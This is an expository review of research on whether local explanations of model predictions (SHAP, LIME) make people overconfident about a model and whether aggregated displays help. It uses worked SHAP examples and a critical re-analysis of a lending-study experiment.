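# Do explanations of single predictions make people overconfident about a model, and do aggregated explanations prevent it?

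## Kinds of explanation and how overconfidence is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a model's outputs in ways people can use. Many accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Most popular tools explain one prediction at a time and leave users to work out how the model behaves in general. Some researchers suspect that this makes people think they understand a model better than they do. Others have built displays that combine many explanations, which might avoid the problem. Tests of either idea need to distinguish between understanding a model, trusting it and following its recommendations, which are easy to confuse.

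In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to play a private lender on a crowd-lending site. For each loan request, the lender saw some facts about the borrower and a predicted risk of default. Each prediction started from 32%, the share of past loans that defaulted. The interface coloured a fact red if it raised the borrower's predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

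The lender still knows little about the next applicant, who also has three dependents but a worse credit history, because the 7 points apply to only one borrower. In another application, the same fact could count for more, for less or in the opposite direction. People generalize from such findings anyway. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine interviewees curves of how one credit applicant's score would change as a single feature varied, and all nine assumed that the trends held for other applicants too.

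### Local, global and aggregated explanations

A *local explanation* (or instance-level explanation) is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. The lender's coloured list is an example. A *global explanation* is an account of how the model behaves across all inputs. A small decision tree can serve as its own global explanation because a reader can trace every path through it, but nobody can do that for a model that combines the votes of a hundred trees.

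Local explanations became popular partly because they avoid this difficulty. An explanation of one case can stay close to what the model did there because it doesn't have to simplify everything else. But van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that nobody knows how far beyond that case the explanation applies, and it may not hold even for a quite similar one.

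Local explanations come in several forms:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one case, and reports the weights.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different, usually better, output.
- A rule gives an if-then condition that the case meets and under which the model nearly always produces the same output.
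- SHAP gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

LIME and SHAP are both *feature attribution* methods. Much of the research on overconfidence uses SHAP, so it helps to understand its arithmetic.

An *aggregated explanation* combines many local explanations into a view of the whole model or of a subgroup of cases. It is one way to get a global explanation, but it leaves out whatever the local ones leave out.

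### What a SHAP value is

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction minus the average prediction. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes the procedure as a random process that adds the features one at a time in random order and credits each with the change it makes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this to the model's expected prediction given the features known so far.

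With two features there are only two orders. Write v(1) for the average prediction when only feature 1 is known, v(1,2) for the prediction when both are known, and v(∅) for the average when neither is. Then the SHAP value of feature 1 is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

and φ₂ is the same with 1 and 2 swapped. The two values add up to v(1,2) − v(∅), the gap between this case's prediction and the average.

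Take an invented lending model with two features. One applicant in five has a past default on record, half have a low income, and the two facts are unrelated. The model predicts a 25% risk for anyone with a clean record, whatever their income. For people with a past default it predicts 80% if their income is low and 40% if it is high. The average prediction is 32%. For an applicant with a past default and a low income, knowing only the default gives 60% and knowing only the income gives 36%. So the default's SHAP value is ½(60 − 32) + ½(80 − 36) = 36 points, and the income's is ½(36 − 32) + ½(80 − 60) = 12 points. Together they make up the 48 points between 32% and 80%. The same sum for all four kinds of applicant gives:

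| Past default | Income | Predicted risk | SHAP value of credit record | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 80% | +36 | +12 |
| Yes | High | 40% | +20 | −12 |
| No | Low | 25% | −9 | +2 |
| No | High | 25% | −5 | −2 |

A past default counts for 36 points in one application and 20 in another. Low income counts for 12 points in one application and 2 in another. The 2 points go to an applicant with a clean record, even though the model ignores income for such people, because half of the calculation adds income before the credit record is known.

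Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, explain where these differences come from. They show that a SHAP value, in the common version that treats features as independent, is the feature's main effect plus a share of every interaction it takes part in. An interaction between two features is split equally between them. In the top row of the table, the default alone adds 28 points and low income alone adds 4, but the two together add 48. The extra 16 points are the interaction, and SHAP adds 8 to each feature's value. A lender who sees "+12" for low income cannot tell that 8 of those points depend on the default.

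### Combining many cases

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) made exact SHAP values fast to compute for models built from decision trees, so that an analyst could explain every case in a dataset and look at the explanations together.

The most common result of aggregating SHAP values is a ranked bar chart. For each feature, the software averages the sizes of the SHAP values over all cases, ignoring their signs, and then sorts the features by that average. In the invented lending model, the credit record scores 11.2 and income scores 4.0. The chart shows which feature matters more overall, but little else. No applicant has an income effect of 4, and without the signs, the chart doesn't show whether income raises or lowers the prediction.

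*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) found the same thing in a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had the third-highest average importance but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people in the data. Hours worked had a much lower average but were in the top three for 34%. A few people with very large capital gains had raised the average for that feature.

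How attributions are averaged also matters. For models that classify text, van der Linden and colleagues examined the global score proposed with LIME, which adds up a word's attributions over every document. They expected common words like "the" to score highly just because they appear in so many documents. Averaging over only the documents that contain the word avoids this problem, but it can give a lower score to a word that matters a great deal for one topic if the word also appears in documents about others.

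Scatter plots keep more of the detail. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the SHAP dependence plot, which shows each case as a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If a feature always had the same effect at a given value, the dots at that value would overlap. Vertical spread means that something else is changing the effect. In the lending model, the dots for low income would sit at 2 and at 12. Lundberg and colleagues give a medical example in which a blood pressure of 180 raised a model's prediction of mortality risk more for younger people. The plot shows that there is an interaction, but a reader still has to find out which other feature is responsible, usually by colouring the dots by that feature's value.

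An analyst can also split the cases in advance, say into applicants with and without a past default, and draw a histogram of SHAP values for each group. In the lending model, this would separate the large income effects from the small ones. The histograms help only if the analyst picks the right split. Lundberg and colleagues also form groups from the data, by clustering people whose explanations are similar.

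### Understanding, trust and reliance

Studies in this area measure at least four different things, and a headline such as "explanations help users" could refer to any of them.

- *Perceived understanding* is how well people say they understand the model.
- *Objective understanding* is how well they do on a test about it. The usual test is *forward simulation*: the person sees a new input and says what the model will output.
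- *Trust* is an attitude towards the model, such as a belief that its outputs are dependable. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires.
- *Over-reliance* is behaviour: following the model's output when it is wrong.

People are overconfident in their understanding of a model when they believe they understand it better than their test results show. Perceived understanding can be higher or lower than objective understanding. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites work in which explanations that revealed the model's inner workings improved people's test results without significantly changing how well they felt they understood it. Neither high ratings of one's own understanding nor low test scores are therefore enough on their own to show overconfidence.

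Trust in a model is only loosely related to understanding it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) discusses experiments in which Lakkaraju and Bastani built explanations that made an unfair model look fair. Someone could read such an explanation correctly and trust the model because of it. A person who learns exactly how a model works may also come to trust it less.

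The difference between understanding a model and relying on it is easier to miss. Forward simulation tests whether people can predict the model's output, but using its advice well also requires some idea of whether that output is right. Chromik and colleagues' loan-default model was 83% accurate on data held back for checking. A lender who could simulate it perfectly would reproduce all of its mistakes, and might well follow them. Another lender might follow a wrong prediction out of haste, without thinking they understood the model. A rise in over-reliance is a serious finding, but it can't show by itself that an explanation made people overestimate their understanding.

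### Three ways to detect overconfidence

Researchers can ask people how well they understand the model, have them apply that understanding, and then ask again. A drop in the ratings suggests that people overestimated their understanding at first. Psychologists developed this procedure to study the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they can explain how something works until someone asks them to. Chromik and colleagues adapted it with a 7-point scale and explained the levels to participants. Level 1 means a person can name the features the model uses and what it predicts, level 4 means they understand which features matter more than others, and level 7 means they know how much particular feature values matter and how they interact.

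The weakness is that ratings can fall for other reasons, such as discouragement after a hard test or a bad mark. Chromik and colleagues gave everyone the same explanations and the same test, with no comparison group that saw another kind of explanation or none. Their design can therefore show that people revised their opinion of themselves, but not how much of the earlier opinion came from the explanations.

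High confidence in wrong answers is a more direct sign of overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of medical risk predictions and asked them to judge statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation didn't contain enough information to judge a statement, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than people who correctly answered that they couldn't tell. The difference was statistically significant for the study's two global explanations (a ranking of feature importance and the model's own structure) but not for its two local ones, which is evidence against assuming that global explanations are safer.

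This measure compares different people, though, and some people are generally more confident than others. Choosing "cannot infer" also admits doubt, so people who choose it may report lower confidence for that reason alone. And the measure covers confidence in a single answer, which is narrower than believing that one understands the model.

The most obvious way to measure overconfidence is to compare people's ratings of their own understanding with their test scores. After exploring the explanations, the online participants in the lending study rated their understanding at 4.75 out of 7 on average, and later got 2.66 of 8 questions right, where guessing would give 1.86. They were probably overconfident, but the two numbers measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap, even if both are converted to percentages. A participant who gives a rating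 of 4 claims to know which features matter most, and someone who does know that can still place a new borrower in the wrong one of five risk bands.

Confidence ratings from 0 to 100 are closer to the scale used for accuracy. In the 2023 study, participants' average confidence was about 67 on the statements that the explanations couldn't settle, but they answered at most 39% of them correctly with any type of explanation. That gap is hard to explain without overconfidence, although a rating of 67 may not have meant that participants expected to be right two times in three.

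Scores also depend heavily on which questions people are asked. In the 2026 credit study, Xuan and colleagues gave one group a chart of feature attributions with a short note and no further help. The group answered 67.6% of questions correctly when the chart contained the answer, but only 28.7% when it didn't and the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". A researcher who had asked only the first kind of question would have reported that people understood the chart fairly well.

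Comparing groups avoids much of this problem. The rating and test scales no longer need to match if people given one kind of explanation rate themselves higher than people given another, but score no better on the same test. The questions are then whether a local explanation raises people's confidence more than their understanding, and whether an aggregated explanation does so less. A study could answer both by giving some people predictions alone, some local explanations and some aggregated ones, all for the same model, and collecting ratings and test scores from everyone. If it recorded only the scores, it might show that people learn more from aggregated explanations, but not whether they also become overconfident.

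## Why one explained case could mislead, and what combining cases can repair

Psychologists have known since 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand ordinary devices, and the same may happen with models. Even readers who judged their own knowledge perfectly would need to be cautious, because it is mathematically possible for two models to behave very differently but have identical explanations for the same case. Combining explanations of many cases can remove this ambiguity, but the most common way of combining them does not.

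### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of how well people judge their own understanding. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale. According to Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used sample explanations of a crossbow at levels 1, 4 and 7. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and that each person had to explain four of them in writing, step by step.

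According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009), participants then rated their original understanding again after each explanation. Next, they answered a question that experts consider central to how the device works, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and rated their original knowledge once more in light of it. Ratings dropped strongly over these steps, and many participants were shocked by how little they had known. The first study had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but the drop appeared in later studies too.

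People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (the plots of films) and procedures (how to cook pasta). A general tendency to boast would have inflated those ratings too, so Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion mainly affects knowledge of how things work. They also found that warning people about a later test made the drop in their ratings smaller but didn't remove it (quoted in a Skeptophilia blog post, *The illusion of understanding*, 2015).

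If the same pattern held for models, people would judge fairly well whether they knew which feature matters most, since that is close to a plain fact, but they would be worse at judging whether they knew how the features combine. This is a guess, but a study could test it by asking people to rate their knowledge of each separately.

Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability, mainly the ability to work out what would happen if things were different. People can feel that they understand something without having this ability. Keil suggested that this feeling serves as a signal to stop looking for more information. The signal is useful because nobody has time to understand everything completely, but it can come too early. A tidy list of feature effects might give a lender this feeling before they have learned much about the model.

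The comparison with devices has limits. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had used zippers for years and first rated their understanding without reading any explanation, whereas users of explainable AI get an explanation first and know the model only through it. Expert explanations in the 2002 studies also made people lower their opinion of what they had known before, so reading an explanation can make people more modest, at least if it is detailed enough to show them what they were missing.

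### Four possible causes

Ylikoski sets out four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed with devices and natural phenomena in mind, so applying any of the four to a machine-learning model is conjecture.

The first is that people confuse what they can see with what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can trace the chain from the pedals to the wheel, and may think they remember what they are only seeing. A lender with the coloured list of borrower facts on screen might make the same mistake. Researchers could test this by hiding the list before asking for a rating. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion most reliably where the mechanism was visible, as it is on a bicycle. A model's mechanism is hidden even from someone looking at its SHAP values.

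People may also mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it does it. Knowing that the brakes stop a car can feel like knowing how the brake lines and pads do it. Similarly, someone who learns that credit history matters to a model might feel that they know how the model combines it with income. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) links this confusion to how people interpret questions. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. When researchers ask how well people understand a device, some may answer the easier question of whether they can operate it. A lender who says they understand a model may likewise mean that they can read its output.

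The third cause is that explanations have no clear end point. A person recalling a country's capital knows what a complete answer looks like, but a person explaining how a zipper works may not know how much is missing. Ylikoski argues that scientists are worse off than the participants in these experiments, because scientists have no correct expert answer to compare theirs with. Users of a complicated model may be in the same position, since its developers may not fully understand it either. But users have one advantage over scientists, because they could predict the output for a new input and then run the model to check. Whether they do depends on the software and how much time they have.

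Finally, people rarely have to explain how things work, so they have little experience of failing at it. This is probably true of many model users, who can read hundreds of explanations without having to produce one. A loan officer who justifies refusals to applicants gets more practice, but may only be repeating the explanation shown on the screen.

### Other accounts of the falling ratings

People may also feel more confident that they understand something when they think experts understand it. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Sloman and Rabb ran four experiments with natural phenomena that were new to the participants. People rated their own understanding higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon, even though they were told nothing about how it worked. This happened only when people supposedly had access to the scientists' explanations, not when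 the scientists were keeping them secret.

This may be more relevant to models than any of the original four causes. An explanation panel is a sign that somebody has worked out what the model is doing and made the result available, the two conditions that raised ratings in these experiments. The panel might therefore raise users' confidence even if they learned nothing from it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly argues that people using search engines and AI systems may feel they know whatever they can easily look up, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust the source. It predicts that such illusions will grow as access gets easier. Neither work tested feature attributions, so a study would need to compare a real explanation with an empty one.

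Other critics doubt that falling ratings always reveal an illusion. Wilson discusses regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people repeat a measurement. This could matter a lot in a study that followed only people with high first ratings. It is a less convincing explanation for a drop in everyone's average, because low ratings should rise as high ones fall. It also doesn't explain why ratings for devices fell so much more than ratings for facts.

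Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, raise the harder problem that ambiguous instructions may be why people rate their understanding lower after writing an explanation. People might first take "understand" to mean "know what it does", and realize only after writing the explanation that the researchers meant "know the mechanism". Their ratings would then fall even if they judged their own knowledge correctly both times. Careful training on the scale reduces this risk, but people may not keep the training in mind through 48 ratings.

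### How far the correction spreads, and how long it lasts

Explaining one thing can make people less confident about others. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments in which explaining one phenomenon exposed the illusion of understanding for unrelated ones. According to Wilson, each participant explained one item and rated six. In two of the experiments, a control group copied out an explanation instead of writing one, and their ratings also fell, though by less. So some of the drop doesn't depend on trying and failing to explain something.

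Wilson asked people to explain six devices and then rate their understanding of those and six others. Ratings fell for both sets, and fell further for the devices people had not explained. The quality of the explanations did not affect how far the effect spread. Roeder's earlier dissertation found a smaller drop for unexplained items than for explained ones, so it isn't clear which drop is usually larger. Meyers's thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), adds six experiments on how far the correction spreads. Meyers also found an illusion of understanding for film plots, where Rozenblit and Keil had found little or none, but, like them, found none for procedures.

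The correction partly lasts. In a second experiment, Wilson brought people back after a week, and their ratings were still lower than at the start, both for devices they had explained and for new ones. Explaining devices again lowered the ratings by more than in the first session, so people had regained some confidence during the week or had kept some unjustified confidence all along.

Explaining one item can also lower people's ratings for others, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. Someone who explains a zipper and then lowers their rating for a speedometer has learned nothing about speedometers. They may have formed a lower opinion of their knowledge in general, or changed how they use the scale. The same could be true of the people Chromik and colleagues tested on a lending model. If the findings on household devices extend to models, a short exercise in predicting one model's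 outputs might also make people more careful with other models, at least for a few days.

### Two models with the same explanation

The illusion of explanatory depth concerns how deeply people understand something. A local explanation adds a problem of breadth, because even someone who understands it perfectly may be unable to tell what the model does in other cases.

Suppose two features, A and B, are independent and each equal 1 in half of all cases. Model f outputs 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. It could be a crude fraud detector in which A=1 means a foreign card and B=1 means a purchase abroad, so that it flags foreign cards used at home and domestic cards used abroad. Model g treats the features separately. It starts at 0.5, adds 0.25 if A=1 or subtracts 0.25 if A=0, and then adds 0.25 if B=0 or subtracts 0.25 if B=1.

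At A=1, B=0 both models output 1. Both also have an average output of 0.5, so SHAP has to divide 0.5 between the two features. In f, knowing A alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, because B could still be either value. A therefore gets no credit when it comes first in the order and 0.5 when it comes second, an average of 0.25. In g, A gets 0.25 in either order. The same goes for B, so the two explanations are identical. The full set of cases looks like this:

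| A | B | Output of f | f: SHAP of A | f: SHAP of B | Output of g | g: SHAP of A | g: SHAP of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

A reader who has seen only the top row might reason that A=1 and B=0 each raise the output, so reversing both should bring it down to 0. That is correct for g, but f outputs 1, so the reader's answer is as wrong as it could be. If the reader applies the same reasoning to all four inputs, they will get every output of g right, but for f they will be right only about the case they have already seen. The explanation is the same for both, so they have no reason to be less confident about f.

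The same explanation fits any model that outputs 1 at A=1, B=0, some number t at the two inputs where A and B match, and 1 − 2t at the remaining input. Whatever t is, the average output is 0.5 and SHAP gives each feature 0.25 at A=1, B=0. Setting t to 0 gives f, and setting it to 0.5 gives g. The explanation consists of three numbers (the average and two attributions), while a model of two yes-or-no features has four outputs, so the explanation cannot determine all four. With 20 such features, an explanation contains 21 numbers and the model has more than a million outputs. Real models are usually more regular than that count suggests, so a guess from one case may well be right, but the explanation doesn't show whether it is.

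Other kinds of local explanation have similar limits. Suppose the fraud alarm goes off only at outputs above 0.75. For both models, a counterfactual explanation would then be that the alarm would not have gone off if A had been 0 instead of 1. A rule such as "if A=1 and B=0, the output is 1" also fits both models. But the rule specifies which cases it covers, which gives readers less reason to apply it to others.

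Here, explaining any one of the other three rows as well would be enough to separate f from g. For larger models, someone has to choose which cases to show, and Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, proposed an algorithm for this. As van der Linden and colleagues describe it, the algorithm gives every feature an importance score, then picks cases one at a time, each time taking the case that covers new features with the highest total importance. A feature counts as covered once a chosen case gives it a positive attribution. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test, users who saw these cases made better choices between models and between features than users who saw random cases.

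That is some evidence that well-chosen cases help. In the example, though, a second case would add nothing to the algorithm's measure, because the first case, A=1, B=0, already covers both features in either model. Yet any second case would tell f and g apart. The measure counts each feature only once, but seeing an interaction requires showing the same feature with different values of the others.

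### Averages and scatter plots

The usual bar chart of mean absolute attributions doesn't separate f from g either. Every attribution in the table has a size of 0.25, so each feature's mean is 0.25 in both models. The chart uses all four cases, but the explanations of any two would be enough to tell f from g. The chart does rule out some of the other models. For example, with t at 0.25 the mean would be 0.125.

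Choosing a different statistic doesn't necessarily help. In both models, A's attributions are +0.25 in half of all cases and −0.25 in the other half, so the signed mean is 0 and the range is 0.5. The histograms of A's attributions are also identical. Nothing computed from those attributions alone can distinguish f from g, because the models differ in which cases get the positive values.

A scatter plot keeps that information. For g, every dot is at +0.25 when A=1 and at −0.25 when A=0. For f, each value of A has dots at both +0.25 and −0.25.

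| Summary of A's attributions | Model f | Model g |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Range | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Histogram of all cases | Half at +0.25, half at −0.25 | Half at +0.25, half at −0.25 |
| Average where A=1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Scatter plot at A=1 | Dots at +0.25 and −0.25 | Dots at +0.25 only |
| Scatter plot at A=0 | Dots at +0.25 and −0.25 | Dots at −0.25 only |

Separate histograms for subgroups can also distinguish f from g, but the obvious way to split the cases may not work. An analyst who suspects that B changes A's effect might draw one histogram of A's attributions for cases with B=0 and another for cases with B=1. For both models, each histogram would show half the cases at +0.25 and half at −0.25. Splitting by A does distinguish the models, because among cases with A=1, A's attributions have both signs in f but only one in g.

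Scatter plots can also hide how features interact. The plot for f shows that something interacts with A, and colouring the dots by B shows that it is B. But suppose a model has three such features and outputs 1 when an odd number of them equal 1. Each attribution is then either +1/6 or −1/6. The plot for A again shows both signs at each value, but colouring by B or C alone leaves the two colours completely mixed. The pattern appears only if the analyst colours by the combination of B and C, which they would have little reason to try.

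Scatter plots also take time to read. A model with 20 features has 20 of them, or 380 if the analyst colours each one by every other feature in turn. Okeson and colleagues point out that developers turn to summary statistics because nobody can compare such plots for hundreds or thousands of features. The bar chart is therefore popular for a good reason, even though it leaves out what a reader would need to predict f.

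### Rare features

Averages also hide features that matter a lot in a few cases. Suppose one feature has an attribution of 0.5 in 2% of cases and 0 in the rest. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Another feature has an attribution of 0.02 in every case, so its mean is 0.02. The bar chart ranks the second feature higher, even though it changes each output only slightly and the first can turn a likely approval into a likely refusal.

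This calculation applies to methods that give an absent feature no attribution, as LIME does for words that don't occur in a document. SHAP measures everything against the average, so the absence of the rare feature would also get a small value, about −0.01. If the feature doesn't interact with others, its mean absolute attribution is then 0.02, the same as for the feature that barely matters, and the chart would still not show the 0.5.

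Okeson and colleagues suggest also ranking features by their range. The rare feature has a range of 0.5, or 0.51 with SHAP, while the common one's is at most 0.04, even if its sign varies. A large range is a reason to look at that feature's scatter plot, where an analyst may find an unusual group of people or a bug. But a single mistyped record can also produce a large range, and the range doesn't show how many cases are involved. It also wouldn't have separated f from g. The range works best alongside the mean, because a small mean with a large range suggests that a feature rarely matters but has a strong effect when it does.

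Averaging only over the cases where a feature is present, as van der Linden and colleagues did for words, would also rank the rare feature first, with a score of 0.5. They also looked at the problem of comparing attributions across documents of different lengths. LIME's attributions for a document add up to roughly the model's prediction, so a word in a three-word review tends to get a larger share than the same word in a thirty-word review. Attributions that are comparable within one explanation may not be comparable across explanations, and averaging ignores this.

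They also proposed a score that accounts for consistency by using Shannon entropy to measure how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes the model predicts. Entropy is zero when all the importance falls in one class and highest when it is spread equally. A word keeps most of its original score if its importance falls in one class, and loses most of it if the importance is spread over many. Entropy alone would favour words that occur only once, because their importance can't be spread over several classes, so the method uses entropy only to adjust the original score.

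Van der Linden and colleagues compared the scores on two text models. One classified 3,000 sentences from film, product and business reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted a larger set of documents into several classes. LIME's own global score did not reliably represent how words affected the predictions, and the alternatives did better. All the scores used the same kind of local explanations, so the improvement came from how the researchers combined them.

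### From the group back to the individual

Okeson and colleagues warn that averages can also lead to ecological fallacies, which are mistaken inferences from a group to its members. For example, a town can have a high average income because a few residents are very rich, so a visitor who assumes that any particular resident is well off will often be wrong.

In model f, an extreme example, A's average attribution among cases with A=1 is exactly 0 because the positive and negative values cancel. Someone who sees that average might tell a customer with a foreign card that the card made no difference to the outcome. This would be wrong for every such customer, since changing A always switches f's output between 0 and 1. Similarly, the rare feature's low rank is correct for the dataset, but telling someone in the 2% that the feature hardly matters would badly misinform them. If those 2% are mostly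 older patients, or patients with a particular illness, the average can hide harm to a whole group.

People who generalize from a local explanation assume that what holds for one individual holds for everyone else. Replacing local explanations with a bar chart could lead them to make the opposite mistake, inferring from the group to an individual, and they might be just as confident in it. A scatter plot makes both mistakes harder because it shows the individual cases and how much they vary. It may also make people less sure of themselves, as Okeson and colleagues found when they showed developers several summaries of the same model. An experiment that compares local with aggregated explanations tests a particular display, so a result for bar charts may not hold for scatter plots.

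## Ratings of understanding before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using SHAP explanations. Participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding during the study, and the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* treats this as confirmation that the illusion occurs in explainable AI. But the online participants' final ratings were lower than their ratings before they saw any explanations, so something other than the illusion probably caused part of the drop.

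### The lending study

Chromik and colleagues used a public dataset of 614 loan requests. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on seven facts about each borrower. Their spreadsheet-like interface showed 16 colour-coded loan requests at a time, one per row. Users could sort the columns, load another 16 requests, or make up a borrower and see what the model predicted. The interface left out effects smaller than one percentage point.

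Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107 were crowd workers with university degrees who took part online by themselves. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. The study had five stages, and participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each one:

1. The crowd workers spent about five minutes looking at 16 requests and their predicted risks, without explanations. The moderated group skipped this stage.
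2. Everyone explored the full interface for up to ten minutes.
3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions.
4. They answered eight questions. Six described a borrower and asked which of five risk bands the model would choose, each 20 percentage points wide. The other two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk.
5. They saw their answers next to the model's, with the SHAP values for each borrower and the number they had got right.

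| Average rating after | Crowd workers | Moderated group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Writing an account had much the same effect on the moderated group as on Rozenblit and Keil's participants, and 19 of the 40 people lowered their rating. The crowd workers applied their understanding twice, in the writing and in the test, and their ratings hardly changed after either. The ratings dropped only after people saw their results, when 72 of the 107 gave a lower rating than before. The survey's claim that confidence consistently falls when people are asked to apply their understanding is therefore too strong.

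The crowd workers also spent less time on every stage. They explored the explanations for 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group. They did slightly worse on the test but were more confident in their answers. Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, attributes this to quick, intuitive thinking. That may be right, but the two groups were different kinds of people, and a moderator on the call could make anyone more careful about what they claim to know.

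The moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the 8 questions right, and the crowd workers got 2.66. Both groups did only slightly better than guessing, but the marking was strict. Someone who put a borrower with a 29% risk in the 0–20% band got no credit for being close. On average, the moderated group's answers were 1.07 bands away from the model's, and the crowd workers' were 1.22 away. This suggests people had learned something about the model, since random answers would be 1.7 bands away and choosing the same band every time would give 1.5 at best.

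This doesn't show in the number of correct answers, because someone who ticked "61–80%" for all six borrowers and guessed on the other two questions would get 2.67 right on average, the same as the crowd workers' mean score.

### Generalizing from outliers

Six people in the moderated group thought aloud as they worked. They started by scanning the colours for patterns and exceptions. One of them sorted the table, quickly loaded new samples, and soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else. A few samples later he found a borrower who didn't fit that rule. Another participant noticed an unusually strong effect and realized that the features must interact.

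The participants reasoned mostly from outliers like these. They often copied the unusual borrower into the what-if tool and changed one fact at a time, or compared two borrowers to see why their risks differed. This is a sensible way to find interactions, and all six realized there were some, but they often misjudged how much the interactions mattered.

Some people generalized from an outlier. One participant, for example, concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, overlooking the effect of another feature. Others assumed that an effect would continue in the same direction, so that if having more dependents lowered the risk, having still more would lower it further. When they found a case that contradicted this, they called the model illogical. Some said it was hard to know when to generalize from an outlier. When they later had to write about the model, some relied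 on these anecdotes and on the colours they remembered.

Six people are too few to show how common each mistake is, but this does show that participants were comparing many cases. A user who sorts the table by credit history, for instance, sees borrowers with the same value next to each other and can check whether the colour stays the same, which is roughly what a SHAP scatter plot shows. The interface therefore already gave a partly aggregated view, and access to many explanations didn't stop people from overrating their understanding.

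But they had to do the combining themselves. Some asked for ready-made groups of similar borrowers, and Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* later proposed an interface that links local and global views. Nobody in the lending study saw a bar chart, a scatter plot or any other global explanation, so the study can't show whether one would have made people less overconfident.

### Why the ratings may have fallen

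After seeing their test results, the crowd workers lowered their ratings to 3.64, which is 0.69 below the 4.33 they gave after seeing only the predictions. If the results had only removed 0.42 points of unjustified confidence added by the explanations, the ratings would have returned to 4.33. People may already have been overconfident after seeing only the predictions. Anyone who gave a rating above 4 was claiming to know at least something about which features matter more than others, which is a lot to learn from 16 rows in five minutes. Or seeing the results may have made people too pessimistic.

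The study had no comparison group that saw only predictions throughout but still wrote an account, took the test and saw their results. Such a group could have helped to show whether the explanations caused the drop in ratings. If its average had fallen from 4.33 to about 3.2, as much as in the group with explanations, there would be little reason to blame the explanations. If it had fallen only to 4.2, the explanations would be a much more likely cause.

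Writing an explanation doesn't always lower people's ratings. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, asked people how well they understood the preparation of drugs for infusion in a hospital, before and after they tried to explain it. Ratings fell from 5.65 to 4.51 when pharmacists did the work, but only from 3.30 to 3.27 when an AI robot did it. Nobody had given these people an explanation of the robot, and they didn't think they understood it very well to begin with. The moderated lending group started at 4.60, so its ratings had more room to fall.

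This is some evidence that the 0.65-point drop after writing wasn't just a side effect of being asked to write, but it's not conclusive, because Meyers and colleagues found that explaining one thing can also lower people's ratings for unrelated things. It also isn't evidence about the biggest drop among the crowd workers, because Gong and colleagues' participants didn't get a mark.

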